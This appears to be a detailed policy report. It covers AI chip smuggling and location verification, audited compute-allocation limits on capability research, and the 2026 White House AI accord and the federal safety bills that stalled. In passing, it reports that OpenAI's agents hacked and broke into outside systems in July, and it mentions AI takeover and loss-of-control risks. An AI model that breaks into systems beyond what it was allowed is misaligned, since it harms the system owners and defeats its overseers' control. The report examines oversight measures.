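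Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) measures the same trade in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100 and a newer chip counts as more than one. Its 90% range for smuggling up to the end of 2025 is 290,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. Feldgoise says it makes a big difference whether the hidden part is 50% or 90% of the total. With 300,000 documented, the total would be 600,000 if half were hidden and 3 million if 90% were.

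Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once said there was no evidence of diversion. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smuggling was taking place (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

The trade is hard to police because chip designers often don't sell to the final user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and any of them can divert it. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a case in which more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, depends on trade data, intelligence, tips and occasional checks abroad. It has very few staff and little money for this work, according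 to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. American officials have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered risky, but the devices can't track the chips after the shipment is unpacked.

### Inspections, attestations and signals

The bill would let the Commerce Department choose among several ways of checking where AI chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three: inspections of the buildings that house the chips, attestations by companies, and signals from the chips themselves.

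An inspector can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a data centre should have 1,000 chips and 100 are missing. If the inspector picks 20 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, there is about an 88% chance that at least one of them is missing. This works only if the owner doesn't know the date or the serial numbers beforehand and the inspector can recognise a real chip. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* warns that some buyers could pass an audit by showing replica servers that don't work while the real ones are elsewhere.

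An attestation is a company's own statement of where its chips are. It costs almost nothing and catches honest mistakes. It is weakest against a company that intends to lie, though prosecutors can use the false statement later.

The third method times a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip replies, and the server measures how long the round trip took. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal travels faster. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most about 3,000 km in total, so the chip is within about 1,500 km of the server. Signals in optical fibre travel at roughly two thirds of the speed of light, which reduces the distance to about 1,000 km. Cables also take detours, and the chip needs time to prepare its reply, so the chip is usually nearer still. A cautious regulator would still use 1,500 km, because a smuggler might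 have a radio link that is faster than fibre.

Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is not in mainland China, even if its exact location is unknown. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there could rule out mainland China only if the reply arrived in under a millisecond, and the chip could use up much of that time preparing the reply. The method therefore needs servers near the chips. Using several servers gives a more precise location, because each reply time places the chip within a circle around that server and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. With a dense enough network, the typical error can fall below 100 km.

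A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can't make the reply arrive early, and so can't make a chip in Shenzhen look as if it is in Singapore. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes timing as the most promising approach because GPS, though much more precise, is easier to fake. The reply must carry a digital signature made with a secret key inside the chip, or any computer near the server could answer in the chip's place. Someone who extracted the key could still fake the chip's location by signing replies from such a computer.

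Whichever method the department uses, a chip's location is of little use without a record of where the chip should be. IAPS therefore suggests combining timing-based location checks with a central registry of chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) pointed out that BIS could use its existing powers to require companies to report exports, re-exports and changes of ownership.

### CSET's assessment

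*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 CSET study by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, assessed five kinds of check: inspection in person, inspection by post, inspection by video, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes GPS, timed signals and estimates from the networks a chip connects to. The criteria were whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only inspection in person and timed signals met all four. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. CSET would let companies use either of these two methods, or any other that comes to meet the criteria. An attestation without supporting evidence would do little better than inventory software, which failed.

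The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips each method would detect and how much it would cost. In every scenario, timed signals detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections. CSET concluded that the best system would probably rely on timed signals, with a small number of inspections.

That is a strong result about relative cost, but it comes from a simulation, and Feldgoise says the signals have serious limitations. One is that a chip may fail to reply for reasons other than smuggling. Suppose smugglers have 20,000 of the million chips abroad, and none of those 20,000 reply. If repairs, power cuts or network faults silence 5% of the other chips, that adds 49,000, so only 29% of the silent chips are smuggled. BIS would have cut its search from a million chips to 69,000, which is a great help to a small agency, but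 it would still have to send somebody to check. It would do better to start with a large order whose chips had all gone silent in the same week.

Feldgoise therefore expects two benefits, more leads for investigators and higher costs for smugglers, but says nobody can know how much smuggling the higher costs would deter. Better leads would make penalties deter more, as in the earlier example of a fine, but here the penalty falls on a reseller in a third country, while the developer in China keeps the chips it has already received.

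### What a location leaves out

Export controls depend on who uses a chip and for what, as well as where it is. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats location, user and use as separate things to verify, and the timing of a signal establishes only the location. In a critic's example published by Tech Policy Press, a chip in a Singapore server could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would reply to the signal in the same way in both cases.

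Renting chips remotely is already an alternative to smuggling them. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, referred to reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Location tracking would not flag these chips, because they are where they should be. If tracking made smuggling harder, more developers would presumably rent.

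A chip's location also doesn't reveal what it is computing. A thousand chips might be used to answer customers' questions, test a model for dangerous behaviour or train its successor, and finding out which requires access to the developer's records. A complete count of a developer's chips would at least show the most computing it could do. But the bill covers chips that are exported or change hands abroad, so it would not count those that American developers keep in the United States.

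### From the first bill to the defence bill

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate in May 2025. On 15 May, eight lawmakers from both parties introduced it in the House, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the two:

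| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after the Act becomes law | One year |
| Companies must report failed checks and tampering | 180 days | One year |
| Commerce Department assesses stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Commerce Department requires the stronger mechanisms | It must | It may, up to two years after the assessment |

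Under the later version, stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until four years after the Act became law, while the whole race in Gan's baseline takes 18 months. If smuggling continues at the 2024 and 2025 rate of about 225,000 chips a year, up to 110,000 more could be smuggled during the extra six months before the first deadline, depending on how well the checks worked. Rehman blames industry pressure for the change, but this is a guess. Later deadlines also give manufacturers time to test a system before they depend on it, and the department is free to act sooner.

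Rehman, who has no legal training, makes two other criticisms that the bill's wording supports. First, the bill describes inspections as "periodic", which could mean regular visits that a smuggler could prepare for. Inspectors of nuclear sites also make random or short-notice visits for this reason. Second, the bill allows but does not require the department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, and the checks are much less useful without one.

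Supporters then tried to attach the measure to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. In June 2026, Huizenga (2026), a Michigan Republican, offered a chip security amendment to the House version. It called for an assessment of ways to detect chips that had been illegally diverted or accessed, and "accessed" could cover remote use. In July, a report carried by the Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), said that the Senate version would include the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports.

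The defence bill itself then met opposition over the war in Iran. Democrats blocked the Senate version, and the House passed its own by only 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The two chambers spent the autumn negotiating a common text. Scott, whose committee oversees export controls in the Senate, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, the day of the Nvidia hearing.

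The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defense bill on 8 December. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) says the text includes the Chip Security Act, and cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days. As of 9 December, neither chamber had held its final vote, so the Act was not yet law.

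The same text deals with part of what location checks miss. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) quotes a former White House official who said the text would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, and would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

### Whether manufacturers can do it

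The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement chip tracking. He said they had never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

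Foster's story is one politician's recollection of private talks about his own bill. He is better placed than most to judge the technical answer, since he was a particle physicist and has designed chips. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters in 2025 agreed with him that the technology was readily available. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says there are also working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips. The fund argues that the change would be small because chips already report their temperature and power use.

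Trade associations reply that the technology needs validation "at a global deployment scale" before the law requires it. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because no company will deploy it worldwide without being made to. The associations' point still has some merit. A prototype can show that a chip answers a signal, but not how many honest customers' chips would stop responding or how long a well-funded attacker with a laboratory would need to extract a signing key. A trial on a few large orders would settle more of this than further argument, and the one-year deadline leaves time for one.

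Nvidia has since weakened the case that tracking is infeasible. Two days before Huang's Senate appearance, IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's chips for BIS audits. The requirement covers customers that Nvidia knows and can refuse to supply, but smugglers are more likely to buy from a reseller. When Nvidia announced the software a year earlier, it would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling.

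### Privacy, cost and trust in American chips

The signals need not reveal anything about a customer's work, only which chip replied and roughly where it is. Some customers will object even to this, and a registry of every advanced chip would show which companies and governments were building up computing power. Military and other secure sites often have no outside connection, so for these the CAIS Action Fund suggests the inspections that the bill allows. Inspections require the site to admit an outsider, and CSET calculates that they cost more per diverted chip found.

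The larger commercial worry is that foreign buyers will distrust chips that report their location to the US government. The July 2025 redraft of the *Chip Security Act* (US House of Representatives, 2025) declares that American technology should be the foundation of AI worldwide. Tracking could work against this aim if it drove buyers to other suppliers, whose chips would also be missing from American records. On the other hand, officials who could check where chips went might approve sales that they would otherwise refuse. China's government has denounced the chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), but it would object to any measure that stopped the smuggling.

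Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that goes further. An advanced chip would need a licence to operate, and would have to prove it had one before it could connect. A smuggled chip would then be nearly worthless, which would penalise the developer that bought it as well as the reseller, without an investigator having to find the chip first. But foreign customers would have to accept that the American government could also withhold licences from chips they had bought legally.

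## Audited reports of how developers use their compute

Location checks cannot show what a chip is computing. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposed that each frontier developer regularly report what share of its compute went to capability research, safety research and serving customers. Independent auditors, ideally with government support, would check the figures. Lifland wrote the proposal for the AI Futures Project, whose numbers Gan used for the three racing labs, and said he had medium confidence in it.

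A week later, on 17 November, Dean and Larsen (2026) published *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which gives a detailed method for producing such reports and proposes using them to move compute away from capability research.

### Why most proposals to slow down would need it

A government that wants to slow AI development has to restrict an input, such as compute, or require safeguards that make the work less efficient. Lifland argues that the second kind of rule usually depends on the first. If a rule bans large training runs until a company has installed certain safeguards, auditors have to check that none of the company's data centres is carrying out such a run. They must confirm that the company is using the compute they can see in the way it reported, and that it isn't using any other compute.

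The same is true of some rules that never mention compute. A deployment lag, for example, requires a company to wait several months before it uses a new model in its own research. To check this, an auditor has to know which models are running on all the company's machines and for whom. The argument is weaker for safeguards on a finished product, because an inspector can test whether a chatbot refuses to help with a cyberattack without knowing how the company used every chip last month.

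Lifland also warns against delaying only the large training runs. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms in smaller experiments, and the unused improvements would accumulate. China or someone else might steal them in the meantime, and capability could jump when the government allowed a large run. To slow the experiments as well, a government needs to know how much compute they use.

Others have reached similar conclusions. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* argues for a hard cap on total research compute rather than taxes on AI output, bans on new data centres or six-month pauses in training. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) says that outsiders can verify the amount and allocation of compute, among other properties of AI development, now or in the near future.

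### From logs to a published report

Dean and Larsen's method starts with a log of everything the company's chips do, measured in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour). For a research job, the log records the owner, the type of chip, the time, and the code and data used. It also records which other jobs the job started and whether an AI agent launched it, so that an auditor can follow a chain of automated experiments. For a customer's request, the log records the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the company will use the exchange for training.

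The company then converts the hours into a common unit, because an hour on a new chip does more work than an hour on an old one. Suppose customers use a million hours on old chips and researchers use a million hours on chips that are 2.5 times as powerful. Research uses half of the hours but 71% of the computing power. The conversion ratio is also debatable, since one chip may be twice as fast as another at training but three times as fast at answering questions. Depending on which ratio the company used, research's share would be 67% or 75%. Dean and Larsen would therefore make each company publish its conversion ratios.

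Next, AI and human reviewers sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that don't. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle because machines were spare, broken or newly delivered.

An outside auditor would check the result, and the company would publish it, perhaps every two weeks. The report would explain the method, estimate the error rate and list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 research projects that the company had classified as unrelated to capabilities, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute in that category had gone to capability research, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 came from that tenth, though a reader would still have to recognise it from a short description.

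Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry a penalty. They would first put the figures in the safety frameworks that California already requires, and later move them to documents that carry real liability, such as a company's financial statements. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the numbers carefully to protect themselves. Financial statements already contain some of this information. Anthropic's filing for its share sale shows that most of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and the company estimates that less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). But this split doesn't separate capability research from safety research, which is the distinction that matters most here.

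### From 66% to 20%

Dean and Larsen illustrate the proposal with a made-up company, before and after it slows down. Larsen and Dean (2026), in their summary of the proposal, give the full breakdown:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
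| Research that does not advance capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together are the capability share, which falls from 66% to 20%. Every other active use grows about 2.7-fold, because the example divides the freed compute in proportion to what each use had before. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, which makes the plan easier for a company to accept than a pause, because it could sell more of its existing models while developing new ones more slowly, provided enough customers wanted them.

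In Gan's model, the speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of its compute, so a company that cut this compute by 70% would still advance at about 55% of its former speed.

Limiting the share of compute that researchers can use also doesn't limit the amount. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* found that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If a company's compute quadruples every year, researchers whose share is cut from 66% to 20% will have as much compute as before the cut after about ten months, though much less than they would have had without it.

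Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% limit starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use that year to set up a more lasting system.

### What a 6% error would mean

Dean and Larsen say their basic method could not verify a slowdown because it is too easy to evade, and a limit would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6% even under that pressure, though this figure does not come from a trial.

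If the figure means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reports a capability share of 20% could actually be using 26%, which is 30% more compute for capability research than an honest rival of the same size. By Gan's square-root rule, it would advance 14% faster and lead by about six weeks after a year. Without an audit, it could secretly stay at 66% and advance 82% faster. The audit would remove most of the advantage of cheating.

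Deciding whom to punish would be harder. If a reported figure can be wrong by up to six percentage points in either direction, the regulator can be certain that a company is within a 20% limit only when it reports 14% or less, and certain of a violation only when it reports more than 26%. A company fined for reporting 22% might have obeyed the rule. The regulator could avoid disputes over the true figure by applying a limit of 14% to the reported one, but an honest company with accurate records would then lose six percentage points of capability research that the rule was meant to allow.

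The error also matters more as the limit gets tighter:

| Limit on the capability share | Possible true share | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 30% |
| 15% | 21% | 40% |
| 7.7% (Gan's best rule with at most a year's delay) | 13.7% | 78% |
| 0.06% (Gan's best rule with no such restriction) | 6.06% | 10,000% |

Audits this accurate could support a moderate slowdown but not the near-halt that did best in Gan's model. A near-halt would be easier to verify by checking that machines were switched off. Six percent of Anthropic's third-quarter compute spending would be about $600 million, more than 16 times the Alignment Project's budget.

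### Where capability research ends

The 6% figure depends on the definition of capability research, which nobody has settled. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. They admit that they cannot draw a precise line and that many cases are borderline.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that meets two requirements. Limiting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, even if companies relabel or rearrange their work, and experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. The simplest definition that meets both requirements counts everything an AI company does as capability work. They want a narrower one, so that companies can use the rest of their compute for safety and for giving outsiders access to their models. They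 exempt narrowly defined safety work and product development, but would drop these exemptions if they proved too hard to judge. They prefer to count doubtful cases as capability research, and they ignore activities that use very little compute.

However, counting too much research towards the limit could reduce some useful safety work. Blomquist and colleagues pointed out that alignment research often makes models more capable too, so it would count towards the limit. A company that had reached the limit could do more alignment research only by giving up other capability research, and it would probably keep the experiments with the most commercial value. The limit could then increase safety work that is easy to separate from capability research and reduce the rest, which may include some of the most useful. A minimum share of compute for alignment research would help, but auditors would again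 have to decide what qualified.

The definition can greatly change the reported numbers. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed compute allocation as one of three public measures of AI development and gave a snapshot of the company's own figures. Safety work took about 6% of its research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company also starts at about 6%, since 4 of its 68 points of research do not advance capabilities. Reclassifying 10 points of reliability work as safety would raise that figure to 21% without changing the research itself.

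The source of safety compute can matter as well as the amount. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, found that moving compute from serving customers to safety research early in the race could lower the modelled probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, with no limit on capability research.

### Trade secrets, customers' privacy and missing compute

Auditors would need to see a company's code, training data and experiments, which are among its most valuable secrets. The public would see much less. The project descriptions cover only work that does not advance capabilities, so the company would not have to describe its next model. But a rival could infer something about the company's plans from the shares of compute alone.

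Lifland considers publication desirable but less important than the audit. A company could show the full figures only to auditors and a regulator, which would be enough to enforce a law. But this would not reassure a rival deciding whether to slow down too, unless the rival trusted the auditors.

Some customers protect their secrets with zero-data-retention agreements, under which the AI company does not keep their conversations. The log would record how much compute these customers used but not what they wrote. If they made up two fifths of customer use in the slowed-down example, auditors would be unable to read the conversations behind about 20% of the company's compute, as much as the whole allowance for capability research. They would have to judge that work from the account, the model and the volume of text, or persuade customers to accept some form of automated check.

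A company's own logs also leave out work done on outside compute. Dean and Larsen are especially worried about this and about misclassified research, because both can distort a report even if nobody intends to lie. They would have each company state explicitly that it is not using outside compute or misclassifying research to get around the limit. An executive who signed such a statement could be liable if it was false.

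Auditors would also need an independent figure for the company's total compute. Its chip rental contracts would help, but these are sensitive too. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, pointed out that Anthropic had not yet filed its contracts to buy computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Over 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through those companies' cloud marketplaces, so a full audit would probably also need the cloud companies' records. A chip registry would give auditors another check if it included chips in the United States.

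Audits between hostile states would be harder still. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that checking only totals, such as the split between training and serving customers, would not be enough. David (in Somerville) (2026) reports in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for checking what chips are computing are not ready to deploy. Dean and Larsen's method relies more on company records, staff and legal liability, which a government can use at home but not in a rival country.

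### When better algorithms need less compute

Even an accurate report of research compute doesn't measure how much progress that compute produces. If a company finds a way to get the same result with half the compute, its reported share stays the same while its progress speeds up. In the earlier example, growth in compute made up for the cut from 66% to 20% in about ten months. If better algorithms also doubled every year what each chip could achieve, making up for the cut would take about seven months.

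A limit on research compute slows the search for better algorithms, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. This is an advantage over a rule that limits only the largest training runs. But a discovery made with little compute, or published by someone else, would still speed up every developer.

Regulators could lower the limit over time or combine it with measures of capability. Anthropic recently published relative figures for its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, thinks pretraining loss could help set the pace of development if regulators used it as one of several measures. Regulators would see a sudden improvement in loss even if the company's compute shares had not changed.

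Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, asks for a simpler figure, the amount of compute used to train each leading model. Companies already know this figure and could publish it at once, without deciding which research counts as safety research. But it would not show how much compute they use for experiments, so it could not replace the fuller reports.

### Replies from developers and critics

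Besides publishing its own figures, Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its risk assessment teams, and monitor measures such as compute allocation. This would provide much of the checking that Lifland wants, but Anthropic would still decide whether to let the evaluators in.

Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move more of its compute from research to serving customers. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) notes that cynics might see this as a convenient choice for a company that is better at deploying products than at making breakthroughs. He says limits on compute are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that they are also fairly easy to game. He would follow them with safety standards that companies must meet before going further, and then with limits on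 the speed of progress.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, would rather stop companies from using their newest models internally than reallocate compute. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) replied that a compute limit is about as good or slightly better, and that the best policy would combine the two. The limit would slow research immediately, while a lag on internal deployment would have more effect in the long run. Lifland thinks both policies would need audits.

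The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would move compute away from automated AI research only after that research crossed a threshold of serious risk. Slowing the research earlier could needlessly delay economic growth and new medical treatments. Regular reports would fit this approach too, because they could start before anyone knew whether a limit was necessary.

### Promises, limits and a bill in California

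Publishing these figures would not make the safe design cheaper or the dangerous one less profitable, so it would change nothing in the first payoff table. It might even make the race worse if a company learned that its rivals were putting more compute into capability research than it had assumed and decided to catch up.

Reports are more useful to companies that would slow down if others did. In late November, Amodei revealed a delay in training at Anthropic (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Rivals cannot tell from an announcement like this whether the company has slowed its research or only moved the compute to other experiments. An audited report every two weeks would give them better evidence, and they could respond quickly if the company's capability share rose again, much as the firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

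A common limit would not depend on such trust, but it would need a law or a binding agreement. California State Senator Josh Becker introduced one such bill, SB 27, in December. From 1 April 2027, it would limit the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier research, though it does not yet specify the percentage. It would apply to companies that have trained a model above a certain size and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. Each violation could bring a daily fine of up to $1 million or a share of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

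Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, strongly support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they think its checks are too weak. Each developer could choose how to measure its computing, which would make the shares hard to compare. The limit also covers only research with models above the size threshold, and better algorithms are making smaller models more capable. The companies would have to publish their compute allocations, but independent verification would not start until October 2028, 18 months after the limit took effect. Until then the regulator could not audit them, so California would have to rely largely on the companies' own figures to enforce the limit.

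## The White House accord of September 2026 and the bills that stalled

Unlike California's bill, which would make a limit on AI research compulsory, the main federal response to the year's AI safety failures was voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, the AI division of SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

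### Four layers of control

The text fits on one page, with a second page for signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) sets out the four layers of controls that each company promised:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack other systems.
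2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalty, enforcer, deadline or limit on speed. *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reported that it doesn't name the auditors either.

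The auditors assess only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are meant to do. If a company tests each model once, just before release, to see whether it helps with biological weapons, the auditor can confirm that the test took place and worked properly. But the auditor has no duty to judge whether one test is enough, or whether the model was already dangerous while engineers were using it internally.

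The auditors report to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires anyone to inform the government, the public or rival companies. Unlike the outside evaluators in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the auditors therefore can't alert rivals to a hidden lead.

*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) pointed out that the six companies already followed several of these practices. The July break-ins by OpenAI's agents showed that the practices had not always worked. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The fourth layer could help because it gives the internal team a way to reach the directors. But OpenAI had set up a board safety committee in 2024, and that did not prevent the break-ins.

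Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force could ask the companies whether they are keeping their promises, but the accord gives it no way to punish a company that breaks them.

### What the bills would have added

Also on 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board and given federal reviewers access to models 45 days before release. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, so it is not known how the other 98 senators would have voted (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

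Warner had introduced a narrower bill in July, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, which would give the National Security Agency access to frontier models at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* explains that the developer would not need the government's approval to release the model and would not have to fix any problems the agency found. The government would need some other legal power to act on those problems. An executive order already lets companies volunteer their models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release.

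In September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which they had introduced a year earlier, would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme before releasing them. A developer that broke the rule would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. That is about 1% of what Anthropic spent each day on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so the minimum fine alone would hardly deter a leading company.

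The toughest terms came from talks between Cruz, the Senate majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*). The senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). Developers would then have to show their precautions before any harm occurred, whereas in an ordinary negligence case the victim has to prove carelessness afterwards.

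Blocking a release would also cost a developer part of its lead, which could deter it more than a fine.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill confidentially in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. Under the draft, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

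The two drafts differ most in who has to go to court. The senators' draft lets the government act first and leaves the company to sue, while Anthropic's requires officials to persuade a judge first, when they may have only the company's own test results as evidence. It would also be hard to prove that a danger such as loss of control is "imminent", because the warning signs may be ambiguous until very late. But Anthropic's draft would protect a company from an official who blocked a model for political reasons, which Anthropic has reason to worry about after its dispute with the Pentagon.

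| | Who checks | Government's power before release | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company and an outside auditor | None | Signed |
| Warner's September bill | Federal reviewers | Access 45 days before | Blocked by Cruz |
| Warner's July bill | National Security Agency | Access 21 days before, but no veto | Not passed |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill | Department of Energy | Release is illegal unless the developer takes part | Not passed |
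| Senate negotiators' draft | In dispute | Can block a model, subject to a court challenge | No agreement |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators | Must first show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Anthropic said it would revise the draft |

Several other proposals were circulating. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, as ArcaMax reported. Senator John Kennedy wanted developers to build in a shutdown mechanism, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework that included a role for federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

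### Why Congress did not act

The Senate talks had stalled before anyone signed the accord, so the accord does not explain the lack of a law. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported early on the morning of the signing that Cruz and Klobuchar expected no committee action before the November elections. Cruz said the two parties had not agreed on a bill. They disagreed about how far it should go and who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

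The accord may still have made it easier for Congress not to legislate. Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

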